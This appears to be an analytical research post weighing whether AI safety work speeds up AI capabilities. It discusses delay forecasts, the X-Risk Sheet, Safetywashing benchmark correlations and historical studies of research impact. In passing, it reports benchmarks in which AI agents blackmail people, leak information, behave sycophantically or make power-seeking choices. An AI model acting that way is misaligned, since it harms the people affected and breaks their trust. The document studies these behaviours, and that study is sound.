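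Losing four days may matter more than it sounds. In the baseline of Gan's model, each extra month of delay removes about 6% of the total hazard, so losing 3.7 days adds roughly 0.7%. If the chance of catastrophe were 10%, that would raise it by about 0.07 percentage points. But if the same 50 people joined a safety field of 500, they would add 10% to its effort, and the formula would give 73 days of extra safety progress. That is 20 times the 3.7 days because the capabilities field is 20 times larger than the safety field, which is Christiano's argument.

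The elasticity is an informed guess. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software. If extra researchers improve only software, in proportion to their numbers, the elasticity is 0.5. It is lower if researchers get in one another's way or have to wait for computing power to test their ideas.

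*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) explores an extreme version of this, in which the only input to algorithmic progress is computing power for experiments. Extra people then add nothing to progress unless they bring more computing power. The paper calls this assumption contestable, and it would be odd if better researchers made no difference.

### What the model leaves out

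Races, in the fourth row, could matter more than anything in the first three, because replacement is negative when a newcomer makes its rivals work harder. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic is doing this now. By racing to superintelligence while trying to set an example on safety, Anthropic induces others both to race and to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is worth it, because he thinks even the best current practices are badly inadequate. Nobody has measured how much extra effort Anthropic's rivals put in because of it. To bring AI forward by two years under this formula, a company and the rivals it provoked would have to add 80% to the whole field's effort for five years. No training programme could add nearly that much, though the boom that followed ChatGPT may have.

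Investment also has a more direct effect than extra staff, because it buys computing power. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of time horizons. The same proportion should hold for increases. If a persuasive demonstration made computing power grow 10% faster for five years, AI would end that period half a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. By this estimate, one graph that excites investors could speed up AI more than hundreds of graduates becoming engineers.

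The formula also spreads progress evenly over everyone's effort, so it cannot represent a breakthrough. An idea as valuable as ReLU might speed up AI by a year or more if nobody else would have had it, but hardly at all if another group would have published it the next month. An average over many researchers hides this difference, so a funder who backs only a few people should not rely on it.

Growth of the field has the opposite effect. If AGI takes a roughly fixed total amount of research, 200 person-years of work (50 people for four years) save less time when the field is larger. If the field grows from 10,000 people to 40,000 before AGI arrives, the gain in the first row falls from 3.7 days to about one day. Early work that mattered a lot at the time can therefore end up having little effect on when AGI arrives.

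AI systems increasingly do AI research themselves. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects them to automate and accelerate much of it in 2027, with superintelligence perhaps most likely around early 2028 if nobody slows down. His evidence includes a METR report on how far Anthropic has automated its research. If he is right, people who finish a safety course today have little more than a year to accelerate AI, and the work of 50 humans is a shrinking share of the total. Someone who improves the systems doing the research could still have a large effect, because the improvement affects far more work than one person could do.

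### What a six-week delay changes

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The announcement led forecasters to estimate the effect of this single company's decision.

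The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thought was slightly too low. Both men could be right, since six weeks can change which company is ahead without much affecting when dangerous AI arrives.

The project makes such forecasts by simulation. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding, and then superintelligence. In the simulation, research effort R is the number of experiments a company can run multiplied by its "research taste", meaning how well it chooses them. Software efficiency S then improves according to

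dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

where β sets how much harder further improvements become as software gets better. AI systems gradually take over the coding and then the choice of experiments, which raises R and speeds up the next round of improvements.

A pretraining delay barely reduces R, because Lifland assumes that the rest of Anthropic's research continues. When training starts in January, the company can use everything it has learned in the meantime, so it makes up about 40 of the 42 days.

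AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple pictures of what happens after a pause. In one, a company catches up with the curve it would have followed anyway, and in the other it resumes at its old speed and stays behind by the full length of the pause. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between. Lifland's estimate is very close to the first picture. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains how a company could catch up. If companies limit training but keep improving their algorithms, they build up unused advances that they can later apply quickly. Someone could also leak or steal those advances, which would speed up other companies.

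A delay has a much larger effect if it keeps new models out of research. Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve AI capabilities. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period when AI automates research would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's latest takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days and 60-day waits by 126 days. The effects accumulate because the waits slow each round of AI-assisted research, but they are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

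These estimates also apply to acceleration, which is a delay in reverse. If a company that trains a model six weeks late makes up nearly all of the lost time, a company that trains one six weeks early should keep only a few days of its lead, as long as the early model does not attract investment or provoke a rival. Safety work that only brings a product launch forward would then have little lasting effect, but work that makes research more productive, or lets researchers use new models sooner, could have a much more lasting one.

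## Why do some say indirect effects should not guide research decisions?

In 2022, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside set out an approach to safety research they called Pragmatic AI Safety. They wanted safety researchers to avoid speeding up AI, but thought researchers should focus on the direct effects of their methods.

Hendrycks and Woodside accepted that indirect effects exist. Companies are more likely to deploy systems that people regard as safe, and any discussion of existential risk may draw attention to AI, and then investment. But they argued against worrying much about these effects, because they thought that making systems safer speeds up AI very little compared with working on capabilities directly, and that the argument for worrying about every possible speed-up "proves too much".

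If researchers should avoid anything that might bring dangerous AI closer, then the few people who know about the dangers of AI should not talk about them, since talking might also bring it closer. Supporters of the argument would reject that conclusion, so the argument proves too much. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that keeping quiet would be self-defeating.

This is a good argument against refusing to take any risk of acceleration, but it doesn't apply to someone who weighs the risks against the benefits. Habryka closed the Lightcone offices partly because he worried about acceleration, but he didn't conclude that everyone should stop discussing AI risk. He thought only some projects were worth the risk.

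Although Hendrycks and Woodside gave no figures, their claim that the effects are very small is an estimate, so they disagree with anyone who says that nobody can estimate indirect effects. They also compared safety work with capabilities work, but a safety researcher usually has to choose between two safety projects. Even if both would speed up AI much less than a job training large models, one might speed it up ten times as much as the other.

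An older reason for ignoring these effects is that if safety researchers don't do a piece of work, someone else probably will within six months. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a post from around the time of the 2019 debate over releasing GPT-2, gives this as the best argument for a rough consensus that safety researchers needn't worry much about advancing capabilities. The writer mostly agreed, having passed up ambitious capabilities projects and then always seen others do them soon afterwards.

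But as far as the writer knew, nobody had studied the question systematically. Researchers might believe the argument because they wanted to continue their work, or because nobody around them was worried. The writer proposed that one to four people study the question for up to two years, if a study still looked feasible after some initial work. They would write guidelines on when to worry about a project, and when to drop it or publish it differently. The writer was "not sure it's really tractable". The 2022 proposals were narrower, and mostly covered effects that researchers could measure in their own experiments.

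### Measuring the balance

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted researchers to measure a method's effects on both safety and capabilities, because they did not trust intuition to show whether it helps safety more. Their main example, which also appears in Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper, is anomaly detection, a model's ability to detect inputs unlike those it was trained on. A program trained to recognise animals should flag a picture of a lorry as unfamiliar, not label it a horse.

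The usual score for anomaly detection is the chance that a program rates a random anomaly as stranger than a random normal input. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted this score against accuracy on ImageNet and found that more accurate models tended to detect anomalies better. Researchers could therefore report progress on safety just by building a better image classifier. But if the trend held, even a model with perfect accuracy would score only about 88%, so better classifiers alone would not solve anomaly detection.

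Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical model with 76% accuracy scores 80% on anomaly detection, and that detection rises one point for every three points of accuracy. One method raises accuracy to 82% and detection to 82%, which is still on the trend. Another leaves accuracy at 76% but raises detection to 84%, which is 4 points above the trend, so only this second method improves the balance between safety and capabilities.

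Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend improving this balance, and suggest that more cautious researchers avoid advancing general capabilities at all. Some people object that they need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are plenty of other problems to work on, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build those systems.

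They also warned about human feedback a few months before ChatGPT came out. They wrote that training a model on people's preferences across many tasks can make it more generally capable, because "users prefer smarter models". They suggested teaching models about lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge.

### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned their advice into a questionnaire called the X-Risk Sheet, which researchers fill in about their own papers. Eight of its 15 questions concern how the work might make advanced AI safer, and the last invites any other comments. The other six concern the balance with capabilities:

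- How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities?
- How might it hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks?
- Does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study?
- Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning or helpfulness?
- Do general cognitive ability or education strongly predict how well people do at the task?
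- Does it improve safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities?

The second question is broad enough to cover indirect acceleration, and some of the completed examples discuss it. One of these, the sheet for a paper on training anomaly detectors with examples of unusual data, says the research could indirectly speed up AI if it contributed to active learning, in which a model chooses the examples it learns from. The sheet discounts this risk because the two fields had so far shared few ideas and active learning was not very powerful.

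Another example is the sheet for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. To run their experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers had modified a popular software library so that GPT-2 generated text faster. According to the sheet, this contributed to capabilities research, but only slightly, because other tools gave similar speed-ups.

In both cases, Hendrycks and Mazeika identified a possible route and judged roughly how much it mattered. In the second, they also considered replacement. They had helped write both papers, and an outside reviewer might have been less generous. Still, their answers show that researchers can consider indirect effects without giving up their projects.

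### Indirect benefits

Hendrycks and Mazeika are much keener to count indirect effects when they are good for safety. They argue from research into industrial accidents that safety depends on a whole system of people, organisations and machines. So requiring researchers to link their work directly to a particular failure would, in their view, leave out many important causes. They want researchers to consider second-order effects on safety culture, incentives and the resources of safety teams, and call such effects "integral to any successful effort toward risk reduction".

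It is hard to accept this and also ignore indirect acceleration on principle. Their own list of indirect causes includes competitive pressure, which can lead companies to cut corners on safety. If people from the safety field start a company and its rivals speed up in response, the founders have added to that pressure.

The same problem appears in their sheet for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which makes models harder to fool by training them on deliberately misleading inputs. They credit the paper with "field-building through creating a metric", a benefit that depends on what other researchers do later. They also mention that others had used adversarial training to improve language models, but do not count this as a gain in capabilities, partly because it was not part of the original work. Their other reason, that this was a one-off improvement with little room for more, is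 better.

Indirect benefits may still deserve more weight than indirect harms, because the safety field is much smaller than the capabilities field. But that argument depends on the sizes of the two effects, so anyone who relies on it has to estimate both.

### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything different from capabilities. They used the title word to mean presenting gains in capabilities as progress on safety.

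They first gave each model a single capabilities score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and language:

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's result on one test, adjusted so that all the tests have the same average and spread. The weights w come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of tests that best separates the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one reverses the other.

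| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in games | −49.9% |
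| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two of the capabilities tests was 67.5%. About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capabilities, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model.

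A benchmark's correlation with accuracy can depend on the formula used to score it. For two measures of calibration, the Brier score and root-mean-square calibration error, the correlations were 95.5% and 20.1%. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error. For a model that is right a fraction p of the time, this term is p(1 − p). A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time. But the term adds 0.24 to the first model's score and only about 0.05 to the second's. Lower scores are better, so the second model looks safer just because it is more accurate.

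Ren and colleagues also set out common arguments for and against working on most of the areas they tested, and found that these arguments were poor guides to how benchmarks correlated with capabilities. This supports setting indirect effects aside, because if plausible arguments can't identify which benchmarks track capabilities, a longer argument about future careers and investors deserves even less trust. But Ren and colleagues wrote the arguments themselves and didn't ask experts to forecast the results, so the study is weak evidence of how well an informed person could predict them.

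Even when the correlation is high, a method can improve a safety score without speeding up AI. For example, teaching a model to avoid a few hundred common misconceptions would raise its TruthfulQA score and leave its reasoning unchanged. Researchers can use the correlations to choose which problems to work on, but they still have to test each method separately.

The group's own summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, advises researchers to choose problems that larger models won't solve anyway. It also says that the ideal training technique would tie as many safety properties as possible to capabilities, so that models become safer as they improve. If researchers succeeded, benchmarks for those properties would correlate highly with capabilities. A high correlation can therefore result from good safety work, and shouldn't count against the people who did it.

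### Later tests of agents

Correlations can change a lot when researchers add models or score a benchmark differently. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. When the researchers weighted safe and unsafe records equally, models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test. The correlation was 0.16 when they counted only how many safe records a model recognised.

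That second figure had been 0.85 for the first nine models they tested. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and another benchmark also disappeared as the number of models rose from seven to 18. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so some of their less extreme correlations might be quite different in another group of models.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and noted early evidence from several that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between capabilities and good behaviour was −0.44 for 21 models, but only −0.16 for 40. Anyone using such a correlation to choose research should check whether it holds in more than one set of models.

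Safety may also not be a single quantity that can be weighed against AI progress. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks measured different abilities and could not stand in for one another. A method could improve the balance on one benchmark and worsen it on another, and researchers who choose their own benchmark may pick the one that makes their method look best.

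### What these checks would catch

The cases of acceleration described earlier show how well the 2022 proposals cover indirect effects.

| Case | Comparing benchmark scores | Filling in the X-Risk Sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Shows slightly lower capabilities at first | Flags it, because helpfulness and following instructions count as general goals |
| Induction heads | Shows nothing, because there is no new method to test | Might lead researchers to mention new architectures |
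| METR's graph | Shows nothing, because METR only tests existing models | Might lead researchers to mention investors |
| Safer products | Shows little if general capabilities stay the same | Treats commercial usefulness as an advantage |
| A course graduate who founds an AI company | Shows nothing | Does not apply, because the sheet is for research papers |

The sheet does better than the benchmarks, but only if researchers think of the right route and admit it. It would not discourage work that makes AI easier to sell. One of its questions treats a conflict with capabilities or economic value as a weakness, because companies under competitive pressure would be less likely to adopt the method. This makes sense if the aim is to get companies to use safety methods, but the same methods may help them sell more AI.

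Measuring capabilities correlations does not help with interpretability either. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability, anomaly detection and the detection of hidden functions because these areas had no well-established benchmarks. They also concentrated on benchmarks where researchers try to improve scores, and excluded tests that only show whether a model has reached some level of capability, such as METR's.

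### Easy to measure

Critics worry that letting indirect effects guide research decisions gives too much weight to effects that are easy to measure. Suppose one safety project raises ImageNet accuracy by half a point, and another produces an insight that leads to a faster architecture two years later. The first has a measurable effect on AI progress, while the second appears to have none. A funder who counts only measured effects would choose the second, even if it does far more to speed up AI.

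The measured benefits can be misleading too. On R-Judge, a model that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, above five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested. Training a model to do this might raise its safety score without changing its general capabilities. That would seem to improve the balance, but the model could not tell safe records from unsafe ones.

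Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that safety depends not only on the model but also on who uses it and where. GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with tasks, such as weapon design, that GPT-2 could not do. Comparing scores before and after training would not show how many more people will use the new model or what they will use it for.

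Hendrycks and Woodside could reply that an imperfect measurement is better than a guess. That is often true when researchers compare two training methods. The measurement is much less helpful when they compare a training method with a course or a theory paper, because it covers only the training method. That leaves open whether anyone can trace the effects of the course or paper, and whether it would be acceptable to ignore those effects if nobody could.

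Researchers could also start a project, watch for harm and stop if they find any. A commenter on *When Is AI Safety Research Harmful* doubts that this is easy, because people who are paid to do something have a reason to keep doing it. It is especially hard to stop them when only specialists can judge the work. Indirect effects make stopping even harder because they can take years to appear. Training with human feedback took more than five years to reach ChatGPT, and by then anyone could copy it.

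### Critics who accept the conclusion

The "proves too much" argument persuades only people who think giving up on safety research would be absurd, and some critics don't. *AI Safety a Climb to Armageddon* argues that safety efforts do more harm than good under three assumptions: AI will eventually fail, a more powerful system will do more damage when it fails, and safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. In the paper's analogy, AI is a climber who is certain to fall, and safety measures are equipment that makes the fall worse by helping the climber get higher.

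The argument is valid if failure really is certain, but safety measures are meant to make failure less likely. Suppose they change the chance of failure from p₁ to p₂ and the damage from D₁ to D₂. They make things worse only if

p₂ × D₂ > p₁ × D₁

If failure is certain without safety measures and would do 10 units of damage, but a failure with them would do 40, the measures are worthwhile only if they bring the chance of failure below 25%. The paper calls its argument surprisingly robust and says the main replies to it all face difficulties. But the result depends on how much the measures reduce the chance of failure and how much more powerful they allow systems to become. If the weaker system would already have killed everyone, the stronger one could hardly do more damage, so any reduction in the chance of failure would be a gain.

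This argument is about the commercial route, which Hendrycks and Woodside thought was minor. A safety measure could leave every capabilities benchmark unchanged and still persuade a company to build and release a more powerful system. Hendrycks and Woodside would have to show that this effect is small, because telling these critics that their argument leads to giving up on safety research would not persuade them.

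Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* calls for a halt to AI development itself. Other critics want researchers to stop most current safety work because AI companies get the results for free and use them to keep building larger models.

Stopping safety research alone would slow AI only if companies then held back. They would probably continue much of the work on reliability themselves, because customers pay for it. The research most likely to disappear is the kind customers don't pay for, such as testing models for deception. That research probably speeds up AI less than the work companies would keep.

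## Can the indirect effects of research be traced at all?

The case for ignoring indirect acceleration starts from the premise that nobody can estimate how a given research project affects capabilities. Governments have asked a similar question about physics, chemistry and medicine since the 1960s, because they wanted to know what their research budgets were buying. Attempts to answer it involve three different tasks:

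- tracing, which starts from a finished product and works backwards to the research behind it
- estimating the average effect of a whole class of work, such as every grant from one agency
- forecasting what a single project will lead to before anyone has done it

Being able to trace the effects of past research doesn't show that anyone can forecast the effects of current research. A historian who can trace the origins of the transistor may have no idea which of today's physics papers will matter in 2050. It may still be possible to estimate the average effect of many papers, even if the effect of each one is hard to forecast.

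### Two studies with opposite answers

In 1965 the US Department of Defense began Project Hindsight to find out whether its spending on science was paying off. Some people thought the department could cut that spending and rely on research that NASA and the National Science Foundation were already funding. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo and a transport aircraft.

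Teams of experienced scientists and engineers looked for features of each system that its predecessor had lacked. They used old files and people's memories to trace these features back to the points where somebody had a new idea and first tested it. They documented 710 of these points, which they called events. According to figures released in 1967, 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. Undirected science, done to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem, accounted for 0.3%, or about two events.

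The National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of undirected science, soon had a study of its own. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, covers magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a way of trapping molecules in a frozen gas to study them. About 70% of the events behind these five innovations were "nonmission" research, meaning research done to understand something, without special regard for its use.

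The best-known explanation for the disagreement is that the two studies looked back over different lengths of time. The Hindsight teams went back only to 1945, or about 20 years, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. Ferrites, which early computers used for memory, first reached the market in the early 1950s, but their history in TRACES begins with crystal chemistry in 1895. In Hindsight's own data, basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, but some undirected research took 20 years or more, so a 20-year window could miss it.

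The TRACES charts let us check how much the window explains. Twenty years before an innovation, scientists had done 70% of the nonmission research but only 38% of the mission-oriented research. A 20-year window would therefore keep 30% of the nonmission events and 62% of the mission-oriented ones. If all the other events were timed like the mission-oriented ones, the window would keep 21 nonmission events and about 19 others out of every 100. The nonmission share would fall from 70% to about 53%, still far above 0.3%.

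Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the starting point. Hindsight compared each weapon with an older one that did roughly the same job, so it did not count any science that both weapons relied on. TRACES started from innovations with no close predecessor, so it counted all the science behind them. The two studies also classified research differently. Hindsight called research undirected only if it was not clearly part of a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission. A physicist's study of crystals, done out of curiosity but funded by a Navy programme, could count as directed in Hindsight and as nonmission in TRACES.

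Both methods also count a major discovery and a small improvement as one event each. The Hindsight report warns against using its findings to judge the value of science as a whole. It notes that people looking for a smaller amplifier would hardly have invented the transistor without knowing any wave mechanics.

The same choices would affect any history of AI. Someone who compares each chatbot with the previous version will mostly find engineering, more data and more computing power, but if they ask where chatbots came from, they will find the 2017 paper on human feedback and the earlier work on learning from human ratings that led to it.

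### Successes without failures

The physiologist Julius Comroe and the anaesthetist Robert Dripps used a similar method for medicine in 1976. They asked specialists to choose the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine from the previous 30 years, then identified 529 key papers behind them. They judged that 41% of these papers reported work that had no clinical aim at the time.

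This result is closer to that of TRACES than to that of Hindsight, as one would expect from a study that started with big advances and set no short time limit. But all three studies covered only successes. They can estimate how much basic research contributed to a success, but a funder needs to know how often basic research leads to one, and the two can be very different.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 basic research projects and 5 out of 100 applied ones contribute to some medical advance. Two-thirds of the contributions come from basic research, yet each applied project is five times as likely to contribute. Likewise, the known cases of safety papers that helped capabilities don't show how likely a safety paper is to do so.

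### Following citations forward

Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with a complete list of projects and following all of them forward. *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) took 365,380 grants, almost all of those the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2007, and looked for links to patents in the life sciences.

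Only 8.4% of the NIH grants led directly to a patent that acknowledged the funding, but 31% produced a paper that a private company's patent later cited. For patents on drugs that reached the market, the figures were under 1% directly and 5% through a cited paper. Counting only the direct patents would therefore have missed most of the grants linked to commercial technology. Capabilities tests of a new safety method similarly miss its effects through later work that builds on it.

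Li and colleagues also compared basic with applied grants. Of the grants aimed at a disease, 35% produced a paper that a patent cited, compared with 30% of the others. The rate was almost the same for research on patients and research on other subjects. Knowing whether a grant is basic or applied therefore helps very little in predicting whether a company will use the results.

These figures include only patents that cite an NIH-funded paper directly, but a patent might instead cite a paper that cites one. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured such chains in 2017, using 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. They found the fewest citations needed to connect each article to a patent. Of the articles that had been cited at least once, 80% linked forward to a patent, and 61% of patents linked back to an article. Linked articles and patents were typically two to four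 citations apart.

These percentages show that science and invention are closely connected, but they greatly exaggerate how often a given paper mattered. Arts and Melluso's *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting* cites a survey of 9,000 academics, who judged that more than half of the papers they had cited had only a minor or very minor influence on their work. If half of all citations reflect real influence, and each link is independent of the others, only one in eight chains of three citations reflects real influence at every link.

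Patent citations are no better as a record of influence. In surveys of inventors, about 50–70% of the scientific papers that patents cited had not been important for the invention. Among patents whose inventors said they had relied on scientific research, 30–65% cited no scientific paper. Li and colleagues note that citations also don't record what people learn while training on a grant.

Arts and Melluso looked for influence that citations miss by searching the full text of 7.7 million US patents for terms that had first appeared in scientific papers, such as "monoclonal antibody". They found at least one such term in 96% of the patents, though only 22% cited a paper. The median borrowed idea was 46 years old, compared with 9 years for the median cited paper. Old ideas become common knowledge, and people stop citing the source. The Hindsight report makes a similar point about Newton's laws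 and Maxwell's equations, which engineers had learned as students.

A measure that finds science in 96% of patents is too broad to show which patents depended on it. A patent may mention "polypropylene" only because the inventor bought some, not because the invention drew on polymer research. The measure is more useful for showing that citation counts miss many links between papers and patents. When Arts and Melluso looked at patents that had very probably built on a particular paper, for example because one of the inventors had co-written it, only 26–56% cited the paper.

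### Natural experiments in funding

Even a perfect record of influence would not show what would have happened without the research. Finding that out requires comparing funded research with similar unfunded research.

The NIH's funding rules provide such a comparison. Committees of scientists score grant applications, but funding depends largely on how an application ranks within its own committee. Two equally good applications can therefore get different results because one faced stronger competition. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) uses such differences to find research areas that received more or less money for reasons unrelated to how promising they were. It estimates that an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.3 private-sector patents.

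The estimate is not very stable. *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), the NBER's May summary of the same working paper, gives the figure as 3.1. Still, both versions support the conclusion that public money produces private inventions that companies would not have made otherwise, at least not at the time. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the work in 2019.

This is the best evidence that people can estimate the indirect effects of a whole research programme, including replacement, even when those effects run through companies that had nothing to do with the original work. An agency that wanted fewer patents could cut its budget, but it couldn't use this estimate to choose between two applications, because the average of one patent per $4.3 million could come from many grants that each helped a little or from a few that helped a lot.

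A safety funder could try something similar if it scored its applications and kept the records. It could compare how often capabilities researchers adopted methods from areas that narrowly gained funding and from areas that narrowly lost it. Adoption would be a better measure than patents, because much important AI work is never patented. The comparison would take a long time, and the areas would be small.

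### What drove algorithmic progress

AI has one advantage over medicine, which is that researchers can put a number on how much a new technique helps. They usually measure algorithmic progress, meaning how much less computing power developers need to reach the same performance. But as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, people can't normally observe this progress directly. They write

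C = A × T

where C is some index of capabilities and T is the computing power used in training. A is then whatever improvement the extra computing power can't explain. Because A is a remainder, it gives no clue to whose ideas produced it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out what the remainder consists of. Ho and colleagues had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues replaced individual components of a small transformer with older versions and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory.

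They could account for an improvement of about 3,360 times. Because the gains multiply, they used logarithms to divide up the credit.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the explained gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6 times | 12% |

Safety research had little to do with either of the two largest changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Researchers at Google invented the transformer while working on machine translation. The better balance came from DeepMind's correction to OpenAI's scaling laws. If developers followed OpenAI's earlier formula, which is unclear for many models, it made training less efficient for two years. But OpenAI's scaling laws also encouraged companies to spend much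 more on training.

This is some evidence that safety research has contributed little to capabilities. But the figures are extrapolated from models with no more than 29 million parameters, and they depend heavily on how fast LSTMs improve with size. They also leave out the areas where safety researchers have probably contributed most. Gundlach and colleagues point out that teaching a model to follow instructions makes it more useful without making its pretraining more efficient, and that the same is true of constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles. InstructGPT would therefore have earned almost no credit in this table. The study also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

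Credit is also harder to divide than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the components they tested and got a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. If each inventor claimed the full gain from their own component, the claims would add up to far more progress than actually occurred. The Hindsight report describes the same problem with weapons, which improved because many small advances worked well together.

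As with Hindsight and TRACES, the answer can depend on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. These models become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but the same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so that comparison shows no growth.

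### Measuring the flow from safety to capabilities

None of this work measures how much capabilities research draws on safety research. People who argue about acceleration rely on individual cases such as human feedback and H3, and they don't seem to have an overall measurement to cite. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, analysed the field's publications and found a large increase in activity after 2015, but that increase doesn't show who used the research. Ren and colleagues found high correlations between alignment scores and capabilities, but these don't show it either. The alignment scores were also highly correlated with the computing power used in training, so a company could have raised them without using any safety research.

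A proper study looks feasible. Researchers could take a random sample of safety papers from, say, 2017 to 2023 and match each one with an ordinary machine-learning paper from the same year and a similar venue. Reviewers would then record what share of the papers in each group had a method or finding that a later capabilities paper used. Telling a rate of 5% from one of 10% would take around 430 papers in each group, the same group size as in the proposed comparison of training-programme applicants.

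Citations would need to be sorted as well as counted, because many are made only out of courtesy. A language model could first separate passing mentions from real use, and people could check a sample. The researchers could also ask later authors how much an idea had helped and how soon they would have thought of it themselves. If another group independently published the same idea within a year, that would be good evidence that someone else would have supplied it without the original work.

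The study should also trace backwards, starting from companies that publish how they built their models. This would catch influence that no longer shows up in citations, and it would cover contributions other than techniques, such as benchmarks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI developers make progress largely by optimising the same metrics they use for evaluation, often without a mature theory of why a system works. If so, a benchmark from a safety group could have sped up AI more than any of the group's theoretical papers.

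For techniques that make training more efficient, the results can be turned into time. Suppose a safety paper contains a trick that gives developers 1.2 times as much from the same computing power. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and they find that efficiency, measured against LSTMs, grew about 2.1-fold. Together that makes 8.6-fold, so the trick is worth

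ln 1.2 / ln 8.6 ≈ 0.085 years

or 31 days of progress. If efficiency did not grow at all, as in the comparison with ordinary transformers, the answer would be 47 days. The choice of baseline therefore matters, but it doesn't turn a month into a decade. Both figures assume that the trick works equally well on large models and that nobody else would have found it.

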